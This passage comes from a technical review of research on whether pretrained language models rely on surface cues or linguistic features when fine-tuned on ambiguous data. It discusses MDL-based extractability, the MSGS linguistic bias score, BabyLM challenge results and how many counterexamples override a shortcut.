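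The choice of outcome measure matters most for GPT-2, whose correlation is strong with the average F-score but not significant with the required rate. One likely reason is that the required rate discards much of the data. It can take only seven values, and a model that scores 0.98 counts the same as one that scores 0.67.

Lovering and colleagues noted that a correlation does not show that extractability causes a model to use a feature, but they drew two conclusions about pretraining. First, for a representation to encode a feature well enough, the feature should be as available to the model as the surface properties of the text. Second, fine-tuning may fail to bring out a feature that the model could learn in isolation, because an easier feature hides it. In these experiments, though, the four pretrained models stopped making errors on cue-only sentences for every pair once the share of cue-only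 examples was high enough.

### Does the ratio predict more than one feature alone?

The hypothesis concerns how hard the target is to extract relative to the cue, so the ratio of their MDLs should predict behavior better than either MDL alone. For RoBERTa, it is barely better, with a correlation of −0.74 for the ratio and −0.73 for the cue's MDL. The target's MDL, which is the ratio's denominator, varies only between 8 and 21 bits, while the cue's ranges from 3 to 45, so the ratio ranks the pairs in nearly the same order as the cue's MDL.

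BERT's results have the same problem to a lesser degree. The hardest target feature took about five times as many bits as the easiest, whereas the hardest cue took almost 300 times as many as the easiest, or about 27 times as many if we leave out the two cues that were almost impossible to learn. Because the difficulty of the cue varied much more than that of the target, the experiments provide better evidence about the cue than about the target.

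T5 is more informative. Without the same two cues, its MDLs for cues and for targets each vary by a factor of about 3.5. The cue's MDL alone correlates only weakly with the required rate (−0.27), while the ratio of the two MDLs correlates more strongly (−0.67). This suggests that comparing the two features helps predict the rate beyond what the cue's MDL does alone.

But in the final version, the target's MDL alone predicts T5's behavior better than the ratio does. The correlation with the average F-score is −0.91 for the target's MDL, 0.57 for the ratio and 0.04 for the cue's MDL. The first is negative because a high MDL means the target is hard to extract. The target's MDL is also the less surprising predictor, because measuring it involves almost the same task as the main experiment. The claim that relative extractability predicts the average F-score better than either MDL alone therefore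 holds for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, but not for T5.

A ratio may also not be the right way to compare the features. Lovering and colleagues also tried the difference in bits, MDL(s) − MDL(t). In the final version of their paper, this raised the correlation with the average F-score from 0.79 to 0.96 for BERT and from 0.57 to 0.73 for T5, but slightly lowered it for RoBERTa.

The ratio and the difference between the two MDLs can lead to different predictions about how much evidence a model needs. With BERT, one pair has a cue of 28 bits (sentence length) and a target of 443 bits (a filler-gap dependency), and another has a cue of 12 bits (an opening word) and a target of 150 bits (agreement). The ratios are similar, at 0.06 and 0.08, so the two pairs should need about the same evidence, but based on the differences, −415 and −138, the filler-gap pair should need much more. When the cue is very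 easy, the difference depends almost entirely on the target's MDL, which may be why the difference is the better predictor for T5.

### How much can 20 pairs show?

Each correlation is quite uncertain because it is based on only twenty pairs. Under a standard approximation that treats the pairs as independent, the 95% interval is about −0.93 to −0.59 for BERT's correlation of −0.82, and about −0.77 to −0.07 for GPT-2's −0.50. The ordering of the models in the table, and small gaps such as that between −0.74 and −0.73, are therefore weak evidence of real differences between the models.

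The pairs are not independent either, because they combine three grammatical phenomena with a few types of cue, and several share templates. If filler-gap sentences were harder for some reason unrelated to extractability, nine of the 20 pairs would be affected. Three training runs per setting are also few, given how widely McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT differed on counterexamples. Chance could move a pair's required rate from one tested value to the next.

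Changing how extractability is measured can also change which models show stronger correlations. When Lovering and colleagues replaced MDL with the area under the validation loss curve, the correlation between the ratio and the required rate strengthened from −0.67 to −0.81 for T5, weakened from −0.82 to −0.64 for BERT, and disappeared for the LSTM (0.02). The overall pattern held in the four pretrained models, but these results don't show that extractability matters more for BERT than for T5.

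*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, tested many more pairs. It used 37 features of short passages, such as whether the text is in Spanish or English and whether it contains code, which gave 663 usable pairs. For each pair, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from 2025, on ambiguous data and tested it on passages where the two features conflict. For example, one training set contained only Spanish code and English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the model relied on the language.

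The researchers then gave each feature a single number, its *strength*, much like a chess player's rating. The difference between two strengths should predict how strongly the model favors one feature over the other:

Δ(A, B) ≈ strength(A) − strength(B)

On a logarithmic scale, relative extractability is also a difference between two terms, one for each feature, since log(MDL(s)/MDL(t)) = log MDL(s) − log MDL(t). When the researchers fitted the strengths on all pairs but one, they correctly predicted the winner of the remaining pair 92.4% of the time. If one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third in 98.4% of cases. Both results support the idea that each feature has a fairly stable strength for a given model, whichever feature it competes with.

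Extractability did not always predict which feature the model learned. After fine-tuning on confident, happy passages and hedged, sad ones, the model learned to classify mood. When the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones happy, it learned to classify confidence instead. No single number per feature can explain this, because such numbers would predict the same feature both times.

This experiment also leaves open whether measuring each feature by itself can predict the outcome of fine-tuning, as Lovering and colleagues wanted to do. The researchers instead calculated the strengths from the outcomes of other fine-tuning runs. Strengths based on linear probes of the unmodified model correlated only weakly with those from fine-tuning. MDL might do better, since Lovering and colleagues measured it by fine-tuning all the model's weights. The post's author relied heavily on AI to run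 the experiments and gives about an 80% chance that the overall story is correct.

### Models that require both features

A high score on the English test sentences does not show that a model uses the target feature alone, because a model that requires both features could score equally well. Only sentences with the target feature but not the other feature can distinguish these two rules, and neither the training sets nor the test sets contained any.

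The required counterexample rate thus shows when a model stops accepting sentences merely because they contain the cue, but the model may still rely on the cue to reject sentences. In the agreement task with "often", a model could reach the 0.99 threshold and still reject "The girls are playing" because the sentence does not start with "often".

Target-only sentences would reveal such a model, but for some features they may not exist. For example, every correct filler-gap sentence has a question word and a gap, and Lovering and colleagues know of no way to build a positive example without them. If the target never occurs without the cue, the two rules agree on every possible sentence and the problem does not arise. But target-only sentences are easy to write for agreement, and Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that using them would have strengthened their argument. They also cite work by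 Jha and colleagues on how added counterexamples can introduce new artifacts.

The number-sequence test provides some evidence about which rule networks learn, because it did include target-only examples. When the target was "contains a 1", errors on both target-only and cue-only sequences soon fell to zero. The network had learned to use the target alone, although a rule requiring both features would have fit the training data equally well.

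The results were different for the harder targets. The networks eventually labeled the "both" sequences correctly, but Lovering and colleagues note that they did not learn to label the target-only sequences correctly. A plausible explanation is that the network first learns the easy cue, which already separates "neither" sequences from the rest. The cue-only examples would then teach it to detect the target only in sequences that contain the cue, since nothing in training requires it to detect the target elsewhere.

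If pretrained models learn in the same way, the problem is worst for pairs with low relative extractability, which also need the most counterexamples. For those pairs, reaching the required rate may often mean that the model has learned to check for the target as well as the cue. The comparison is uncertain because the hard number tasks had ratios of 0.002 or less, while BERT's lowest was 0.05, and because the LSTM had no pretraining to help it recognize the target in new contexts.

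In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in a pretrained model. They trained GPT-2 with rewards instead of labels and tested it on both target-only and cue-only prompts. With the easiest target feature, the model earned high rewards on target-only prompts even without counterexamples. In one other task, adding cue-only examples to the training data improved its results on target-only prompts. In the remaining tasks, most of which had hard targets, the model did not learn the right behavior for target-only prompts from these examples. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it may have learned a separate response to each of the three kinds of prompt in its training data, which would leave it without a rule for target-only prompts.

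## Does more pretraining make models prefer linguistic features?

Lovering and colleagues compared features within already pretrained models. In 2020, Warstadt and colleagues asked how a model's choice between features changes with more pretraining text. They pretrained copies of RoBERTa on between a million and a billion words, then fine-tuned each copy on ambiguous data.

Their experiments separate *representing* a feature from *preferring* it. A model represents a feature if it can learn to classify sentences by that feature when no other feature fits the labels. It prefers the feature if it still uses that feature when another fits the labels equally well. A model must represent a feature to prefer it, but it can represent one feature and still use another, as BERT seemed to do with semantic roles on HANS.

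### The MSGS test set

Warstadt and colleagues built the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS, pronounced "messages") from four linguistic features and five surface features.

| Type | Feature | Sentence with it | Sentence without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | The main verb is in the "-ing" form | Cats who eat mice are purring. | Cats who are eating mice purr. |
| Linguistic | Has an irregular past-tense verb | The cats slept. | The cats meow. |
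| Linguistic | Has an adjective | Lincoln was tall. | Lincoln was president. |
| Linguistic | Is a control construction | Sue is eager to sleep. | Sue is likely to sleep. |
| Surface | The first word is "the" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | Contains "the" | That cat chased the mouse. | That cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | "The" comes before "a" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased the mouse. |
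| Surface | Is longer than a set number of words | The cat chased a mouse. | The cat meowed. |
| Surface | Is in title case | The Cat Chased a Mouse. | The cat chased a mouse. |

The control construction is the least familiar of these. In a control sentence such as "Sue is eager to sleep", Sue is both the one who is eager and the one who would sleep. "Sue is likely to sleep" differs by only one word, but it isn't a control sentence, because "likely" describes the whole event of Sue sleeping rather than Sue.

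Pairing each linguistic feature with each surface feature gives 20 ambiguous tasks. Nine *control tasks* (unrelated to the control construction), one per feature, have labels that match only that feature. They test whether a model can detect the feature. A model that cannot detect adjectives will follow the surface cue whatever its preferences, so its result on an ambiguous task with adjectives would not show which kind of feature it prefers.

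The test sentences come from different templates than the training sentences. A network trained and tested on the same templates can get a perfect score by memorizing them, even when the labels are random. When a task depends on knowing particular words, such as irregular verbs, those words also differ between training and testing. Many of the sentences are odd ("The lawyer was sinking all canoes"), but plausibility is unrelated to the nine features.

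### One task and its bias score

One of the 20 tasks pairs the "-ing" main verb with the presence of "the".

| Used for | Sentence | "-ing" main verb? | Contains "the"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, label 1 | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes |
| Training, label 0 | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no |
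| Testing, label 1 | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no |
| Testing, label 0 | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes |

All four sentences contain a verb that could mislead a model, which comes after the main verb in the training pair and before it in the test pair. A model that had learned to check only the first verb would get both test sentences wrong. It would also do badly on the control task, which has new templates at test time too.

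Half of the MSGS test sentences are target-only examples, which the English tests of Lovering and colleagues lacked. MSGS can therefore distinguish a model that uses the linguistic feature alone from one that requires both features.

The *linguistic bias score* is the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic labels on the test sentences:

LBS = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

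Here TP and FN are the numbers of sentences with the linguistic feature that the model labels 1 and 0, and FP and TN are the same counts for sentences without it. Suppose the test has 1,000 sentences of each kind, and a model gives the label 1 to 700 of the "-ing" sentences and 200 of the others. Its score is

(700 × 800 − 200 × 300) / √(900 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,100) ≈ 0.50

This model agreed with the linguistic labels 75% of the time. A model that always follows "the" gets every test sentence wrong and scores −1, while one that always follows the verb scores 1.

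Scores near 0 are harder to interpret. A model might follow each feature about half the time, or it might handle the new templates poorly. A model that outputs 1 only when both features are present would label every test sentence 0, and one that outputs 1 when either is present would label every test sentence 1. In both cases the formula divides by zero, and the score is set to 0 by convention.

### Results without counterexamples

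Warstadt and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books. They trained 25 candidates for each of the three smaller amounts and 10 for the largest. For each amount, they kept three models of equal size that best predicted held-out text. The thirteenth model was RoBERTa-base, the public version, which Facebook pretrained on an estimated 30 billion words.

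The models trained on 1 million words had hardly learned English. Their perplexity was between 134 and 153, which means their predictions of each missing word were about as uncertain as a choice among that many equally likely options. Perplexity was about 11 with 10 million words, 5 with 100 million and 4 with 1 billion.

On the control tasks, most models scored near the maximum on most features. The exceptions were adjectives and the control construction, on which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly. Warstadt and colleagues left out a model's results on an ambiguous task if the same model, fine-tuned with the same learning rate, scored below 0.7 on the control task for either feature.

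On the ambiguous tasks, by contrast, where training included no counterexamples, all 12 of the new models mostly followed the surface cue. Only RoBERTa-base fairly regularly preferred linguistic features, and it too followed the cue much of the time. It stood out most on the tasks with "the", where it was the only model that usually adopted the linguistic feature, even though the word's presence matched every training label.

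The size of the preference depended heavily on the cue. Most of the models preferred the linguistic feature to sentence length, even without counterexamples. They strongly preferred title case to linguistic features, and preferred "the" and word order somewhat less strongly. An overall score for "linguistic bias" therefore depends partly on which cues the researchers chose. A test set with more cues like length would have raised every model's score.

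Extractability could explain these differences. RoBERTa's vocabulary treats "Cat" and "cat" as different items, so title case changes the model's input at nearly every word. To detect length, the model must compare the sentence's length with a threshold, and MSGS varies length by adding subordinate clauses. But BERT could easily detect length in one of Lovering and colleagues' filler-gap datasets, so extractability would have to be measured on the MSGS sentences themselves.

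### Does pretraining mainly teach which features matter?

Warstadt and colleagues concluded that models learn to represent linguistic features from little text, and that most of the pretraining needed for a linguistic preference goes into learning which features matter. The preference appeared somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words, which they noted is roughly the amount used for ELMo and BERT, the first pretrained models to do very well on language-understanding tasks. They suggested that earlier language models may have been less useful because they were trained on less text than this.

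The choice of features makes the first half of this conclusion look stronger than it is. Warstadt and colleagues dropped several other linguistic features that their models failed to represent. One was whether a sentence contains a pair of opposites, such as "little" and "big", which only RoBERTa-base could learn. The four that remained were therefore ones that models learn relatively early, and even so, two of them required about 100 million words. Pretraining seems to add new features over the whole range from 1 million to 30 billion words.

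The evidence that more text creates the preference also depends on a single model. RoBERTa-base has the same design and number of parameters as the other models, except the smaller ones trained on 1 million words, so size cannot explain the difference. But its pretraining text also included news, other web pages and stories, any of which might matter. The study included no models trained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words, so the results don't show where the change happens. The 12 new models also give some support for an effect of quantity, since those with more pretraining needed fewer counterexamples before they switched to the linguistic feature.

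A third difficulty is that the control tasks measure final accuracy, not how easily a model reaches it. Pretraining could keep making linguistic features easier to extract long after a model can pass the control tasks. If so, the relative extractability of the linguistic feature would rise, and Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis would predict the same shift in preference.

The paper's measurements hint that more pretraining makes models prefer linguistic features. RoBERTa needed 8 to 21 bits for the grammatical target features, while BERT, with about a tenth as much pretraining text, needed roughly 90 to 440. Bits are hard to compare across models, but relative extractability, which is a ratio, also differs. RoBERTa's easiest cue took 3 bits, so its ratio was at least 3/21, or 0.14, for every pair of features, while BERT's lowest was 0.05. This is still weak evidence about the amount of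 text, because the two models also had different training procedures.

A direct test would measure the MDL of all nine MSGS features in all 13 models, which is feasible because Warstadt and colleagues released both the models and the data. If the MDL ratios rise with pretraining and predict the bias scores, "learning which features matter" may just mean making those features easier to extract. If the ratios stay the same while the bias scores rise, pretraining must teach a preference that extractability does not capture.

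### Small models in the BabyLM challenge

If models needed billions of words of pretraining to prefer linguistic features, models trained on far fewer words should not prefer them. Many models of this second kind came from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to pretrain language models on about as many words as a child hears. Its first edition, in 2023, had one track for models trained on 10 million words and two for models trained on 100 million. More than half of the official training text was transcribed or scripted speech.

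The organizers used a reduced version of MSGS with six ambiguous tasks and five control tasks. They released it only two weeks before the deadline so that teams could not design their models around it. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) reported mostly negative bias scores in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. For comparison, they tested RoBERTa-base and the largest version of Llama 2, which both had far more pretraining. Meta trained Llama 2, an open model, on 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows these two models and the two entries with the highest averages among the leading models.

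| Linguistic feature and cue | Llama 2 | RoBERTa-base | ELC-BERT | Contextualizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control construction, contains "the" | 0.93 | 0.46 | −0.51 | 0.88 |
| Control construction, "the" before "a" | 0.23 | −0.58 | −0.46 | 0.71 |
| "-ing" main verb, contains "the" | −0.77 | −0.95 | 0.71 | −0.32 |
| "-ing" main verb, "the" before "a" | −0.96 | −0.94 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Adjective, contains "the" | −0.19 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
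| Adjective, "the" before "a" | −0.74 | −0.57 | −0.53 | −0.35 |
| Average | −0.24 | −0.37 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

ELC-BERT and Contextualizer had each trained on 100 million words. ELC-BERT changes how a network's layers connect, so that each layer takes a weighted mix of the outputs of all earlier layers and learns the weights. Contextualizer changes the data, by joining pieces of text from different contexts into new training samples. Its developers repeated this 40 times, which gave as many samples as a dataset of 4 billion words. A version of ELC-BERT trained on just 10 million words averaged −0.01, also above Llama 2. (The challenge's overall results show higher MSGS averages, such as 0.47 for ELC-BERT and 0.26 for Llama 2, apparently because they include the control tasks.)

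The scores for single tasks suggest that a model's preference for linguistic features varies by task. Llama 2 strongly preferred the control construction to "the" but preferred either surface cue to the "-ing" verb. ELC-BERT did the opposite for both features. A model's average over six tasks therefore depends heavily on which tasks are included.

RoBERTa-base preferred the linguistic feature to "the" in two of three tasks, in line with the 2020 results. The exception was the "-ing" verb task, where it scored −0.95. In 2020, Warstadt and colleagues had highlighted tasks like this, which involve a verb form in a particular position, as cases where RoBERTa-base did not rely on "the". The BabyLM organizers had removed sentences with words that were rare in their small corpus, which left 7,306 training sentences for this task instead of about 10,000, and they may also have used different fine-tuning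 settings. Whatever the cause, RoBERTa-base's preference in this task does not seem robust.

### What repeated runs show

The official BabyLM scores also depend on chance. *Not all layers are equally as important* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2023), which introduced ELC-BERT, fine-tuned the 100-million-word model with three random seeds and three learning rates. The model's average score over these runs was −0.26, compared with 0.10 in the official results. For the "-ing" verb against "the", the official score was 0.71, but the mean was −0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.88. Since scores range from −1 to 1, such a large deviation means that most runs ended close to one extreme or the other, so the same pretrained model sometimes learned the verb rule and sometimes the word rule.

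BootBERT, another entry, fell even further, from −0.22 in the official results to −0.68 over 15 runs. Samuel (2023), who developed BootBERT, points out in *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* that the official evaluation used the same examples for validation and the final test, so teams that tuned their settings on those examples could get inflated scores. Contextualizer's 0.24 may also be partly luck, because it is among the best results of 162 submitted models.

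ELC-BERT's repeated average of −0.26 is almost the same as Llama 2's −0.24, so its lead over Llama 2 looks doubtful. But even a tie is hard to explain by data quantity, because Llama 2 was trained on more than 10,000 times as much text.

Samuel, and Charpentier and Samuel, also tested several other designs with repeated runs, so we can compare the effect of more text with that of a different design.

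| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| BootBERT | −0.77 | −0.68 |
| T5 | −0.68 | −0.57 |
| RoBERTa | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| OPT | −0.64 | −0.44 |
| ELC-BERT | −0.45 | −0.26 |
| LTG-BERT | −0.43 | −0.42 |

Training on ten times as much text raised the average for every design, but by at most 0.2 and in two cases by only 0.01. The gap between the best and worst designs trained on 100 million words is larger, at about 0.4. Another variant of ELC-BERT, which rescales each layer's output to the same length, reached −0.13. The measured gains from more text may be slightly too high, because BootBERT, ELC-BERT and LTG-BERT used smaller networks for the 10-million-word versions.

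These results are consistent with the 2020 finding that RoBERTa-type models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed surface cues. RoBERTa pretrained on 100 million words still does. But the results also show that the amount of text is only one influence on a model's preferences, and that in this range the design and training method matter more. Llama 2's score shows that a huge amount of text does not guarantee a linguistic preference, but the model differs from RoBERTa in so many ways that this is weak evidence about the effect of quantity alone.

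Models can also be trained for longer by making more passes over the same text. ELC-BERT made over 450 passes through its 100 million words, so it processed about as many training samples as BERT, whose dataset was some 30 times larger. But long training alone does not seem to be enough to make models prefer linguistic features. In *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM*, Jumelet, Langedijk and colleagues (2023) increased the number of passes over 10 million words from 20 to 200. Accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, rose from 73.5% to 76.6%. The MSGS score, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose only from 79.2 to 80.9, and it was already 80.7 after 40 passes. That score averages control and ambiguous tasks, so it could hide a moderate change in preference.

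### Control tasks in the small models

The small models also provide evidence that a model can represent a feature without preferring it. In *Mini Minds*, Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023) found that their models mostly scored above 0.9 on the control tasks, except for the control construction, and lower on the ambiguous tasks. In Charpentier and Samuel's runs with 100 million words, RoBERTa, T5, LTG-BERT and ELC-BERT all averaged a perfect 1.00 on the control tasks for both the "-ing" verb and "the". Yet when the two features competed, their averages ranged from −1.00 for T5 to −0.01 for ELC-BERT. The control scores could not have predicted that difference, though a measure of how hard each feature is to extract, such as MDL, might have.

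In other tasks, the models did not represent the features well enough for a fair comparison. LTG-BERT scored only 0.50 on the control task for word order, so its average bias score of 0.20 for the "-ing" verb against the order of "the" and "a" may reflect trouble detecting word order rather than a mild linguistic preference. The result for the variant of ELC-BERT with rescaled outputs is more convincing, with a bias score of 0.65 and a control score of 0.99.

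OPT is a more extreme case. Trained on 100 million words, it scored 0.14 on the control task for "the", so its bias scores of −0.02 and 0.11 on two of the tasks with that cue are almost no evidence of its preferences. Of the five 100-million-word models in that comparison, only ELC-BERT averaged above 0.7 on the control task for adjectives. The 2020 rule would have excluded many of these results, but the BabyLM averages include them.

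A stronger linguistic preference also did not mean better performance on ordinary tasks. BootBERT averaged 79.2 on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks, compared with 77.8 for LTG-BERT, but its bias score was much lower, at −0.68 compared with −0.43.

### Later editions of the challenge

The organizers no longer used MSGS in 2024. For models trained on text, Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, list BLiMP and its supplement, a selection of GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, and a new test of world knowledge. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the official tasks for 2026, which do not include MSGS either. Models that year were fine-tuned on seven language-understanding tasks, including MNLI. A model can score high on MNLI while relying on word overlap, as BERT did in 2019. The official results for 2024 and 2026 therefore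 cannot show whether newer small models have a stronger linguistic preference, and the 2023 comparison with large models stops at Llama 2.

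## How many counterexamples override a surface cue?

In published experiments, the number of counterexamples it took to stop a model from relying on a surface cue ranges from about ten to more than half of the training set. Differences between models and features explain some of this range, but much of it comes from how researchers supplied the counterexamples and how they defined success.

### Unlearning the cue without learning the target

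A model that stops relying on the cue does not necessarily learn the target feature. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, measured the two separately. Their number sequences and network were nearly the same as those Lovering and colleagues used later, and the cue was again the presence of a 2. They added between 0 and 100,000 cue-only sequences and, independently, between 0 and 100,000 target-only sequences to 200,000 ambiguous ones. With ten amounts of each kind, four target features and three runs per setting, they would have had 1,200 networks, but a few runs failed, leaving 1,191.

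They varied the two kinds of counterexample separately because one is usually much easier to produce than the other. For the word-overlap shortcut in MNLI, templates can produce any number of cue-only counterexamples, which are sentence pairs that share all their words without entailment. Entailed pairs without shared words probably have to be written by people. According to Jha and colleagues, most earlier work on adding counterexamples used the cue-only kind.

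A regression across all the networks gave these coefficients, with controls for the total number of examples and the balance of labels.

| Examples added | Effect on accuracy for cue-only sequences | Effect on accuracy for target-only sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-only | 0.37 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Target-only | −0.14 | 0.46 |

The coefficients are on a standardized scale, where one step is roughly a thirtyfold increase in added examples. They are more useful for comparison with each other than as changes in accuracy. Each kind of counterexample mostly helped with sequences of its own kind, and cue-only examples had almost no effect on target-only sequences.

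The 0.03 is an average over four target features, and the effect differed between them. When the target was "the first two numbers are equal" or "the first and last numbers are equal", cue-only examples helped with target-only sequences (0.19 and 0.16), though they helped three to four times as much with cue-only sequences. When the target was "two neighboring numbers are equal", the coefficient was −0.05 and not significant.

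When the target was the easiest feature, "contains a 1", the network needed almost no counterexamples. It relied on the 1 alone even with only ten cue-only sequences in the training data, one for every 10,000 sequences with both features. When the target was equal neighbors, 100,000 cue-only sequences were not enough. The network stopped relying on the 2, but it did not use the equal neighbors properly unless the data also contained a great many target-only sequences.

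These results agree with the idea that harder features need more evidence, but MDL does not rank the hard features consistently. Jha and colleagues measured about 250,000 bits for equal neighbors and 120,000 for equal first and last numbers. Lovering and colleagues used a very similar network and found the reverse order, with 242,000 and 398,000 bits. Both studies found a very large gap between easy and hard features, but the order among the hard ones seems to depend on details of the training.

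### From one cue-based rule to another

Small additions often made a network worse at some sequences and better at others. To explain this, Jha and colleagues compared the network's pattern of errors with the pattern that simple rules would produce.

| Rule | "Both" | "Neither" | Cue-only | Target-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive if the cue is present | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Always positive | right | wrong | wrong | right |
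| Always negative | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Positive if the target is present | right | right | right | right |

Without counterexamples, the networks generally behaved as if they followed the cue. As Jha and colleagues added up to about 2,000 target-only examples, or 1% of the training data, accuracy on target-only sequences rose while accuracy on "neither" sequences stayed flat or fell. The networks' behavior seems to have shifted from the first rule in the table toward "always positive". They still labeled sequences with a 2 as positive, but now also labeled more of the sequences without a 2 as positive.

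At this stage, the network had not learned to tell target-only sequences from "neither" sequences. Learning to do so would have widened the difference between the rates at which it labeled the two kinds positive, but that difference stayed flat, so every gain in accuracy on one kind was matched by a loss on the other. Above about 2,000 examples, accuracy rose on all four kinds together, which no rule based on the cue alone can produce.

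Cue-only examples had a similar but noisier effect in the other direction. Small numbers of them moved the networks toward "always negative", which raised accuracy on cue-only sequences and lowered it on "both" sequences. With more of them, the networks began to use the target, but only partly. For the two hardest features, accuracy became perfect on every kind of sequence except target-only, where it never became high. A network would produce exactly this pattern if it predicted positive only when both features were present.

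The rules describe how the networks behaved on test sequences, but the networks cannot have followed them in training. With 2,000 cue-only sequences and 100,000 "both" sequences, a network that labeled every sequence containing a 2 as negative would mislabel about 98% of those sequences. Jha and colleagues suggest that a network with too few counterexamples to learn the target picks up other patterns that work in training, such as particular pairs of numbers. Those patterns fail at test time because the test sequences use different numbers. The averages also mix very different networks, since each point for one kind of counterexample averages over all ten amounts of the other. Jha and colleagues call this part of their analysis qualitative and informal.

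The effect of each kind of counterexample also depends on how many of the other kind are in training. When the target was equal neighbors and training included at most 10 target-only sequences, no number of cue-only sequences reduced the errors on target-only sequences. When target-only sequences made up about 1% of the data, adding cue-only sequences sometimes increased those errors.

A developer who adds cue-only examples to the training data and then tests only on cue-only examples will see a large improvement, even if the model has merely become more reluctant to give a positive label. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because gains on one kind of example can cancel losses on another.

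### How pretraining changes the number needed

Jha and colleagues used networks that had to learn every feature from scratch. Warstadt and colleagues ran a comparable experiment with pretrained models on MSGS, their test set of sentences that pair a linguistic feature with a surface cue. They replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 ambiguous training sentences with counterexamples, and borrowed the term *inoculation* for this.

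Inoculation made it possible to compare models that all follow the cue when the data are fully ambiguous. If one of these models switches to the linguistic feature after 30 counterexamples and another needs 100, the first has the weaker preference for the cue, even if both started with bias scores near −1. The table shows where the linguistic rule began to overtake the surface rule across all 20 tasks combined.

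| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at the switch | Number out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | no complete switch by 1% | more than 100, if any number is enough |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | already partway at 0% | few or none |

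More pretraining therefore reduced the number of counterexamples needed, but three inoculation levels are too few to show how quickly. The thresholds for the models trained on 10 million and 100 million words fall in the same interval, so they could be close together or differ by a factor of three.

Individual tasks can differ considerably from this overall pattern. Title case, here paired with irregular past-tense verbs, was one of the hardest cues to override. RoBERTa-base adopted the linguistic rule after 10 counterexamples in 10,000. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words did so reliably only with 100 counterexamples (1%), although the billion-word models usually switched with far fewer on other tasks.

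The models pretrained on 1 million words eventually stopped relying on title case but never switched to the verb rule. Jha and colleagues' networks behaved similarly on hard targets, dropping the cue without properly learning the target. However, Warstadt and colleagues note that all the features in the earlier study are closer to the surface cues in their own study than to grammar. A model can check whether two numbers match from the string alone, without any knowledge of language.

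In these tasks, a few dozen labeled sentences affected a model's choice about as much as billions of words of pretraining. This comparison overstates how useful the labeled sentences are, because each set corrects one cue in one task, and someone has to know about the cue to write them. Pretraining shifted the preference on many tasks without anyone identifying the cues.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

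A counterexample rate of 0.1% was enough for RoBERTa-base to override title case. Lovering and colleagues also tested a rate of 0.1%, but the two training sets were quite different.

| Experiment | Ambiguous examples at the start | Counterexamples | What 0.1% means | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | 200,000 | cue-only and target-only, varied separately | 200 | accuracy on each of the four kinds |
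| Lovering and colleagues, number sequences | 200,000 | cue-only | 200 | errors on each of the four kinds |
| Lovering and colleagues, English | 2,000 | cue-only | 2 | F-score above 0.99, without target-only tests |
| Warstadt and colleagues | 10,000 | cue-only and target-only together | 10 | linguistic bias score on both kinds |

The kind of counterexample matters because cue-only examples still fit the rule that a sentence needs both features to be labeled positive. MSGS counterexamples contradict that rule because they come in matching pairs, one with only the linguistic feature and one with only the cue. A model that needs 0.3% MSGS counterexamples in its training data to rely on the linguistic feature alone might never learn to do so from cue-only examples, however many it sees.

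Cue-only examples are all negative, so they also change the balance of labels. When they make up half of a training set, only a quarter of the examples are positive, and a model can improve its training score a little just by giving fewer positive labels. Paired counterexamples keep the labels balanced.

The difference between 2 and 200 examples matters for another reason. Suppose a training set has N examples, a share p of them are counterexamples, and a model that follows the cue pays an extra penalty ℓ on each one. Following the cue then costs

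average extra loss = pNℓ / N = pℓ

For a given rate of counterexamples, the average loss from following the cue does not depend on the size of the training set. At a rate of 0.1%, it is the same with 2,000 examples as with 200,000. If this average determined which rule a model learns, percentages would be the right unit for measuring counterexamples.

But a model can also avoid the penalty by memorizing the exceptions, which is easy if there are only two. Two hundred varied exceptions are harder to memorize. They also make the target feature easier to identify, because two sentences may have several other things in common. If these effects decide the outcome, the number of counterexamples matters more than their share of the data. The number of passes through the data matters too. Warstadt and colleagues trained for five passes, so a model saw each of its 10 counterexamples five times.

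To separate the effect of the number of counterexamples from the effect of their proportion, researchers would have to hold the number fixed and vary the size of the training set. None of these three studies did this within a single task. Jha and colleagues say they cannot tell whether their turning point is better understood as 2,000 examples or as 1% of the data.

### Do easier shortcuts need fewer counterexamples?

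Lovering and colleagues found that models needed more counterexamples when the cue was easy to extract relative to the target. A later study of question answering seems to have found the opposite. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, concluded that the easier a shortcut is to learn, the smaller the share of counterexamples a training set needs.

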